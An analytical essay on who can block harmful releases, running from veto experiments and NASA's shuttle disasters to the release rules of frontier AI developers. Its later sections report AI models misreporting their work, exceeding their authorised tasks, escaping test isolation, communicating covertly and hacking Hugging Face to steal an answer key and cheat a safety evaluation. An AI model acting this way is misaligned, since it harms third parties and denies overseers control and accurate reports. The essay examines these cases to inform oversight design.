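A smaller test with 48 runs varied rank and power separately to see which one the reviewers deferred to. Power over the reviewer raised the error rate from 29% to 54%, while a senior title, without regard to power, lowered it by 8 points. The effect of power could be chance (p = 0.07), because only 8 of the 24 matched pairs differed, 7 with more errors under power and 1 with fewer. The result is suggestive evidence for moving a veto holder out of the proposer's reporting line.

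A procedural fix also looked promising. Ma and colleagues required an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer's finding became official. In 20 new runs, the reviewer never wrongly blamed the supplier and always completed its report. They ran this test with only one model.

In another of their workflows, agents had to send a contract to a reviewer, and only one candidate had access to the policy that revealed the contract's flaw. In 149 of 240 runs, the agents sent it to someone else. Of the changes tested, removing time pressure reduced these errors most. A firm can give its best-informed team a veto and still lose the benefit if a hurried colleague decides which releases that team sees.

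### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments both gives a person the right to stop a finished release and varies what the teams know and how much risk they accept. They are also limited as evidence about human firms because the researchers invented the tasks, often so that the safe choice and the profitable one had to conflict. The results therefore show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated service company in which five agents, including one for risk and compliance, left a false billing record in place after the truth came out. The post is unusually open in reporting that several earlier scenarios had produced no such failure.

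Most of the teams also consisted of copies of one model, whereas a product manager and a safety engineer have different training and temperaments. Unlike employees, the agents could block a launch without risking a promotion or their relationships with the people whose work they stopped.

A direct test could use people in the roles of the running example: a proposer, a safety reviewer and a chief executive. The experimenter knows which candidates are harmful and varies three things independently:

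- **Authority.** The reviewer can advise, block, or block subject to an override by the chief executive.
- **Information.** The reviewer sees all the proposer's test results, or only the proposer's recommendation.
- **Risk thresholds.** Real payments set these. The proposer gains 1 for a harmless release and loses 4 for a harmful one. The reviewer gains 1 and loses either 4 or 19.

The hundred candidates could be the earlier mix of 60 with a 2% risk of harm, 30 with a 12% risk and 10 with a 52% risk. The theory then makes sharp predictions about how many get released, with the expected number of harmful ones in brackets:

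| | Reviewer can only advise | Reviewer has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds, all results shared | 90 (4.8) | 90 (4.8) |
| Same thresholds, recommendation only | 90 (4.8) | 90 (4.8) |
| Different thresholds, all results shared | 90 (4.8) | 60 (1.2) |
| Different thresholds, recommendation only | 90 (4.8) | 0 (0) |

A veto should make no difference when the proposer and the reviewer accept the same risk. When they accept different risks, it should remove three quarters of the harmful releases if the results are open, and stop all releases if the results are hidden. If the chief executive shares the proposer's threshold and sees all the results, her override should bring releases back to 90. Departures from these numbers would be the most interesting result. For example, if a reviewer with a veto let through some of the middle group, that would show how much people dislike blocking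 a colleague.

To distinguish a 48% release rate for harmful candidates from a 12% rate, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the experiment would need about 22 harmful candidates in each condition. If one candidate in ten is harmful, that means about 220 candidates per condition, or 2,640 across twelve conditions. If each group of three people judges 20 candidates, the experiment would need 132 groups, or about 400 people. In practice it would need more, because decisions within a group tend to be similar. If a reluctance to block releases halved the effect, it would need about five times as many people.

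Some additions to the experiment would connect it to the earlier results. Letting the proposer set the reviewer's bonus in half the groups would test the effect of power with real money. A condition in which the reviewer can repair a candidate as well as block it would separate the effects of these two rights, both of which the safety lead held. The experimenter should also record how many test results the reviewer opens, since a veto may change how thoroughly people check as well as what they decide.

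A pilot with language-model agents could be cheap. Agachan and colleagues spent about $48 in total on the 86 laptop reports. A pilot would show whether the instructions make sense and which conditions differ most, but measuring the effects of pay, friendship and reputation would still require human participants.

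## Why a right to block may go unused or be overruled

In a laboratory, the experimenter makes sure that the reviewer sees every candidate and has time to judge it, but a firm does not guarantee this. A veto stops a harmful release only if its holder knows about the release, has time to study it, can object without ruining her career, and is not routinely overruled. If each of these conditions held for 80% of harmful candidates, independently of the others, all four would hold for 41%. The safety team in the running example, which catches 70% of the harmful candidates it reviews, would then stop only 29% of all harmful candidates.

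### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) investigated both the failure and the decision to launch.

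The contractor Morton Thiokol made the booster motors and certified them to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Marshall certified them to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, was responsible for the final review. Formally, this was review in series, the arrangement that Heimann analysed, and a refusal at any level could have held up the flight.

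On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. On the coldest launch so far, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C), soot had blown past the first O-ring in two joints. The engineers thought that cold rubber would seal more slowly, but they could not say by how much, and a launch at 75°F (24°C) had also let some soot through. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

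For a short time this worked as a veto. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disputed the engineers' reasoning and objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case with sketches and photographs but stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. The most senior manager present then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided to recommend launching, and Thiokol rejoined the call to say so. Nobody spoke when Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone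 disagreed.

Thiokol withdrew its objection; NASA did not overrule it. The commission concluded that Thiokol did so at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Thiokol's senior manager said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. Lund's explanation is the most useful for anyone designing a review. He said Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it was not. He noticed the change only days later. Once the burden of proof had moved, gaps in the engineers' data counted in favour of launching, so the review now approved by default instead of blocking, although nobody had changed its rules.

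The officials above Marshall had no chance to use their right to stop the flight, because Marshall did not pass on Thiokol's objections. Reinartz had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about other problems, including rough weather where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the O-ring issue a matter for his own level, already resolved. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of the objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had, though that is easy to say after a disaster.

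NASA also had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite any of them to the telephone conference. In a chapter on the "silent safety program", the commission described how weak their position had become. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. The chief engineer at headquarters had twenty people, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. In 1983 NASA had also narrowed its reporting rules, so most problems at Marshall no longer had to be reported to the programme manager.

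### How accepted risk crept upward

The O-ring damage had been increasing for two years. In the type of joint that later failed, it occurred on one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. After severe damage to a related seal in 1985, Marshall placed the next six flights under a launch constraint, which marks a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy waived it every time. In effect, one project office held both the veto and the power to override it. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers.

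According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission saw ineffective communications and management at a centre that already knew of the hazard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting something worse, that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains how the archives changed her mind. She worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and interviewed many of the people herself. She found that the apparent violations were NASA's normal procedure. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked a member of the commission, appeared in the paperwork for parts all over the shuttle,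 because before any launch engineers had to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

Diane Vaughan called the pattern she found at NASA the normalization of deviance. After a flight came back with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage as a possible danger, then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more damage. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier assessments themselves. Doubts also dropped out of reports as they moved up the levels of review. The lowest level had thick packs of charts and day-long arguments, but the top level had two pages and ten minutes.

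The successful flights must have seemed stronger evidence of safety than they were. At least eight flights had returned safely despite damage in this type of joint. Even if each of those flights had a 10% chance of disaster, there was still a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight would return safely.

The commission and Vaughan agree that NASA came to tolerate the damage. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the commission said that managers had come to see the seal problems as an "acceptable flight risk". The two disagree about who accepted the damage and whether doing so was misconduct. The commission concluded that managers ignored worried engineers, while Vaughan argues that both groups reached the same conclusion under the same cost and schedule pressures. Her evidence about the rules is detailed and convincing, but it does not prove that everyone who signed a waiver believed it was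 justified, since people can follow a procedure without believing in it.

If the commission is right, a safety officer with a veto and access to the engineers might have stopped the flights. If Vaughan is right, the same officer would probably have approved every flight until the last, having read the same assessments and found them in order.

### An independent technical authority

After Challenger, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. Foam from its fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found a safety culture in which people were trying to hold together what was left of a once robust system. The Board had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the silent one of 1986.

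The board's main proposal was an independent technical authority with more than a veto. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters, not the shuttle programme, would fund it directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," a board member told Warwick, a reporter for *Flight International*.

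In the Challenger case, an outside body with sole control of waivers would have had to examine Marshall's six waivers. The power to define an anomaly is less obvious but may be more important, because whoever decides what goes into the anomaly log also decides which problems a veto holder hears about. Aldrich testified that Marshall did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to his office. In the software company, the equivalent would be a rule that exempts "minor updates" from review and lets the product team decide which updates are minor.

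In response, NASA created an independent engineering capacity, and a task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. On that flight, in July 2005, the tank again shed a large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying to redesign it. The foam loss does not show that the new authority failed, because a reviewer cannot remove a danger that engineers do not yet know how to fix.

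### When reviews take longer than releases

A veto holder who hears about every release may still lack the time to review them all. Suppose the safety team needs five days for each review and a new candidate arrives every four days. The backlog then grows by one day of work with each candidate. After 100 days, a new candidate waits 25 days for its review to begin, and after a year the wait is about three months.

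There would still be a queue even if candidates arrived slightly less often than the team could review them. If each review took five days and candidates arrived at random, an average of six days apart, the mean wait before a review started would be 12.5 days, because several candidates would sometimes arrive close together and at other times the team would have nothing to review.

A company under pressure to launch will not tolerate a three-month wait. If it neither adds reviewers nor slows its releases, it has to shorten the reviews or let some candidates skip them. Both can be expensive. With full reviews, a hundred candidates are worth 24 to the safety team:

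| Per hundred candidates | Harmless released | Harmful released | Value to safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate gets five days | 81 | 3 | 24 |
| Four-day reviews that pass 40% of harmful candidates instead of 30% | 81 | 4 | 5 |
| One in five skips review, chosen at random | 82.8 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| One in five skips review, all from the lowest-risk group | 83.0 | 3.3 | 20.6 |

Letting a random fifth of candidates through removes the whole benefit of the veto, but very little is lost if that fifth comes from the earlier group of 70 with a 2% risk. So a company with too few reviewers should sort its candidates by risk before it shortens any reviews, provided that somebody can identify the low-risk ones without reviewing them.

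AI tools have made this problem more common by speeding up the work that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, and the paper's preferred, more cautious estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

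The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Because the total had tripled, people still commented on more changes than before, but about nine times as many went through without human review.

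The company did not obviously suffer. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the old reviews had caught little. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that nobody understands any more, and the company had the unusual advantages of unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Reviewing a code change is also a smaller matter than reviewing a release, and a firm that cuts back on code review may come to rely more on release review without noticing.

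Public code shows a broadly similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which people use AI most than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. For changes from "fleet operators", the most heavily automated group, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. In open-source projects more broadly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. The fastest approvals went to contributors with little or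 no ownership of the code, whose work would normally be reviewed most closely.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated part of its release review. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks to society. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve such changes. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for new and complex issues. The documents suggested that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

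The arithmetic behind Meta's defence is sound, since sorting by risk loses the safety team little in the example. But the defence also depends on the questionnaire, which is answered by a product team that wants a quick approval. Even an honest team may miss a risk that a specialist would have asked about. As a safeguard, human reviewers could check a random sample of the candidates that the system had called low-risk. If the company expected 2% of them to be harmful and the reviewers found 12%, it would know that the sorting had failed. Outsiders have no such figures for Meta.

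### The personal cost of objecting

Boisjoly said he left the room that night feeling badly defeated, but he told the commission that managers had a right to decide after hearing an engineer. Interview studies in technology firms help to explain why many people in his position would not have argued as long as he did.

In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd published a study based on interviews with "ethics owners", the employees responsible for handling ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. The study identified three habits of thought that shape the job: companies trust talented engineers to work out ethics for themselves, look for technical fixes such as checklists, and expect ethical choices to make commercial sense. An ethics owner who thinks a product should not exist has little to offer such a company, because her objection doesn't provide a technical fix or bring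 in revenue.

For a 2021 study, Bogdana Rakova and three co-authors interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. The interviewees often described firms that acted on a risk only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Nobody in particular was accountable for the outcome, and the firms rewarded people for other things. A veto is poorly suited to these conditions because it has to be used before a release can attract bad publicity.

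In 2023, Sanna Ali and her co-authors reported on interviews with workers who try to put their companies' ethical principles into practice. These workers struggled to get attention in firms organised around launches, and to show results in firms that rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships their influence depended on. Because they had little formal support, raising a problem became a personal risk, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups.

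All three studies rely mainly on people whose job was to raise concerns, who may remember the arguments they lost better than those they won. The studies also cannot show how often a concern was justified. But all three found that objecting has drawbacks for the person who does it, and a formal veto removes only some of them. In the running example, a safety lead who blocks a candidate with a 12% risk expects to save the company 1.4 by her own values. She would still approve the candidate if avoiding the product team's resentment mattered more to her than that saving. She would be most likely to give way in borderline cases, so her record would look like that of someone with a higher risk threshold.

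An objector's status in the firm may protect her better than the wording of her rights. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested a similar idea in 2013 with data on large US bank holding companies. Their index of risk-management strength included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

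Cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and lend carefully, in which case neither causes the other. The study also measures rank and independence without isolating the effect of a right to block. Still, its findings are consistent with the simulation, in which reviewers checked less and made more errors when the proposer had power over them.

### The case for and against overrides

The safety team in the running example is a fairly good reviewer, but it blocks sixteen of a hundred candidates, seven harmful and nine harmless. If nobody can override it, the company loses all nine harmless ones. A chief executive also answers for the whole firm and must explain both lost sales and harmful products, whereas a safety team usually hears only about the products that did harm. The chance of an override also gives the team a reason to find evidence that would persuade others, as Che and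 Kartik's adviser does.

However, a chief executive needs strong evidence to justify overruling a single block. The risk among the sixteen is 7/16, or 44%. Suppose the chief executive orders a fresh review, as good as the first and independent of it, and the new reviewer approves. The risk falls to 20.6%, which is still just above the product team's threshold of 20%, so one approval is not quite enough even by the values of the team that wants the release. A second such approval would lower the risk to 8%, and a third would bring it below the safety team's threshold of 5%. A chief executive who overrules a block after a persuasive meeting with the product team has usually seen much less evidence than that.

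Frequent overrides can also lead a safety team to expect to be overruled whatever it finds. The team then has little reason to look for problems, much like the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model. It may stop objecting, and the company will record fewer overrides even though its review has got worse.

One remedy is to make overrides costly. Let an override cost the chief executive an amount c, whatever happens afterwards, and let her share the product team's view of harm. She then overrides only if (1 − p) − 4p is greater than c, or

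p < (1 − c)/5.

When c = 0, her threshold is 0.20. At c = 0.75, for example because she has to spend days persuading the board, it is 0.05 and she is as strict as the safety team. A written record, open to the board or the public, instead hurts her mainly if the product turns out to be harmful. If the record adds 15 to her loss in that case, her threshold is 1/(1 + 4 + 15), again 0.05. Both arrangements lead to the same decisions in this example, but the record doesn't penalise her for correcting a real mistake. It therefore seems the better choice, at least where harm comes to light while she is still there to answer for it.

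In 2006 NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled his chief engineer and his head of safety, who had both declined to recommend the second shuttle flight after Columbia because of the remaining danger from foam. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two officials accepted that the danger was more to the vehicle than to the crew. The shuttle returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right, just as the safe return of earlier flights with damaged O-rings was weak evidence that the O-rings were safe. But everyone knew who had objected, who had made the decision and what their reasons were.

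The harder it is to overrule a veto holder, the more reason others have to persuade her to withdraw her objection. In the Challenger case, Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the launch depended on Thiokol changing it. Once Thiokol had done so, there was no override to record. A firm that requires a written reason for every override should therefore also require one for every withdrawn objection, and send both to the next level up before the release. Under such a rule, Aldrich would have received the engineers' original recommendation along with the one that replaced it.

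## Who can stop a release at frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish rules on who approves a release. Most of these rules give the final decision to the people who run the company. OpenAI is formally an exception, because a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt a release.

| Rules published in 2025 | Who recommends | Who decides | Separate body that can block |
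|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None; the board and a trust can advise |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | None |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | None |
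| Meta | Reviewers from several fields | A team of senior leaders | None |

Companies revise these rules often. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework allowed the general release of a model with certain dangerous abilities only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework required staff to argue, among other things, that a model's benefits outweighed its remaining risk, which is close to the comparison behind the threshold formula. Meta's Frontier AI Framework barred the release of a model rated high-risk until safeguards lowered the rating.

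Under Microsoft's and Meta's rules, a safety team can advise executives against releasing a model, but the executives can release it anyway.

### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group includes staff from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI (2025), the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership, so it can advise against a release but not block it. The group also determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for judging when a model is safe to release. That role may give it more influence than its advice does, for the same reason that the Columbia investigators wanted an independent body to decide what counted as an anomaly.

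The Safety and Security Committee sits above the company's management. In an early statement, OpenAI gave the power to delay a release to the committee "along with the full board". The committee's position became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions. The terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025):

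- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and not to the company that sells the products.
- It can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
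- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

The California memorandum also promises a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

Formally, this is more than a veto, because the committee can specify the safeguards it wants, not just accept or reject those the company offers.

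Neither agreement gives the chief executive a right to override the committee. However, nonprofit directors who wanted a release could in principle weaken the veto, because the nonprofit can change the committee's authority if it gives California's attorney general advance notice. It does not need his consent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers who criticised the restructuring, noted in September that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements set a late October deadline for appointing a second director who served only the nonprofit, and OpenAI had not yet named one.

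The best public evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that in many other cases it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that there had been no pushback.

The committee has therefore used its power, but the testimony does not show which models it delayed, for how long, or what it found. Two formal requests could mean that the company submits few dangerous models or that the committee misses many. The committee's members serve part-time, and the lawyers found no public evidence that it has its own staff. They also noted that OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which actions count as "safety and security".

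The committee's right to go beyond the thresholds matters because the thresholds can be out of date. OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached "critical", the framework's highest level. It then rated its GPT-6 Astra model critical for cyber ability while the April 2025 version was still in force. The company was rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It is also unclear how much staff support the reviewers have. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

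OpenAI's newer wording is looser than the agreements. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. But it says only that the advisory group "may" review the review's conclusions, with oversight by the committee, and does not promise that every model will go to either body.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches its safeguards to its models' abilities. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for safety work, and on Risk Reports about the company's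 models.

Anthropic's old commitment to pause was a limit agreed in advance, like an error budget. Under version 3, a pause also depends on someone judging how far behind competitors are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a "significant" lead means six months, the condition for a pause will almost never hold.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. In the running example, the safety team values releasing an average candidate at −1.0 and blocking it at 0. If customers would respond to a block by using a rival's product, and the team values the resulting harm at −1.5, then releasing is the better choice, even for a team that cares a great deal about harm. But the rival's safety team can reason the same way, so each company can cite the other and both can release products that both would rather hold back. A company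 that wants to release also has an incentive to believe that its rivals are close behind.

### Releases without the required review

The best-documented case of a missed review at a frontier developer involves Microsoft and OpenAI, which ran a joint safety board to review new models before public release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, but later confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later.

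By Microsoft's account, nobody overrode a veto. The board did not review the trials until they had begun, so it could only have blocked them by withdrawing something people were already using. Calling the trials small may also have made them seem exempt from review, so a firm needs a rule on how many users a test can reach before it counts as a release.

Musk's lawsuit produced a similar claim about a later model. His lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer assumed Molo's facts and did not judge whether they were true. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported, but the case centred on Musk's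 complaints about the company's move away from its charitable origins, so the verdict provides little evidence about the review.

Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's earlier board, testified that its members had lacked confidence that they "were informed and could make informed decisions", according to Courthouse News. That board could dismiss the chief executive, a stronger power than a veto over one release, but it depended on him for much of what it knew.

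In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a dispute more about safeguards than approval (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Companies can face penalties under the law for breaking their own published safety rules, which makes the rules harder to ignore but also gives companies a reason to promise less. *Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI promised less in May 2026, when it published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the law. Among other differences, the framework does not have the Safety Advisory Group decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

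### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in tests for deception. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back for instructions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These faults are worse in combination, because a user who gets a false report of the work is less likely to notice that the model exceeded its instructions.

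Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the halt to the press. She said that anything to do with safety involves a trade-off, and that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. In a list of incidents, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

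None of these accounts mentions a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group or a block by the Safety and Security Committee. In November OpenAI wrote that "we" hold back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when they need more time, but did not say who decides. Based on the public record, management therefore appears to have made the decision on the advice of safety staff.

The committee's veto may still have had an effect. Managers who expect the committee to block a release can withdraw it first, much as the proposer in Lubensky and Schmidbauer's model avoids any proposal the veto holder would reject. But management might have made the same choice without a committee above it. To find out, outsiders would need to know whether the committee saw the test results before the decision and what it said about them.

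Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra avoided an additional danger but left users with GPT-6 Astra, which had its own problems. On the day of the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites the finding and adds that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later versions and work on the faults.

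Jackson gives the company credit, partly because the decision was bad for business. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. A company that blocks its own product at such a time is probably taking the test results seriously.

### Harm before any release review

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before anybody had to decide on a release. The largest began in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents built on its models tried to break into computer systems inside an isolated environment. *Not For Private Gain* pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

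1. From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages on an improvised board.
2. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
4. The agents regained access to the internet, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with more than 17,000 separate actions.
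5. OpenAI realised about a week later that its own models were responsible, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

According to a multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the aim was to steal an answer key so that the agents could cheat on the safety evaluation. The damage therefore came from a test whose results a release review might have used.

OpenAI's committee may have had the formal authority to stop the tests, since its remit covers model development as well as deployment. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The responders who looked at the activity on 27 June saw no need to stop the tests. The company's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

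Other developers had smaller incidents of the same kind. KTVU reported that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three organisations, which Anthropic discovered after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Meta said that a misconfiguration by an outside testing firm had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company.

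The running example shows how much this limits a release veto. Suppose that a harmful candidate does 2 of its 19 units of harm during testing and the other 17 after release. Ten in every hundred candidates are harmful, and the company tests all of them, so it loses 20 units before any review. The value of the whole process to the safety team falls from 24 to 10, because the seven harmful candidates that it blocks now do 2 units of harm each. Even a perfect reviewer, who passed every harmless candidate and stopped every harmful one, would achieve only 70 instead of 90. Better release reviews can't recover those 20 units, so the company would have to make its tests safer or run fewer of them.

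On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over unsafe development and testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control but disclosed only 27 to the public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are accurate, a board committee that relied on public disclosures would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

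### Pauses and waiting periods

After the summer, companies began to put controls on training and internal use as well as on release.

| 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Pauses some training and testing as GPT-6 Astra approaches the critical level in cyber ability |
| September | OpenAI | Halts training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Describes safety reviews between research, internal use and public release |
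| 30 November | Anthropic | Delays the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks |

The 11-day halt followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training had used a flaw in the handling of internet addresses to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. Without such a tool, someone with the authority to stop a test might not be able to do so before the damage spread.

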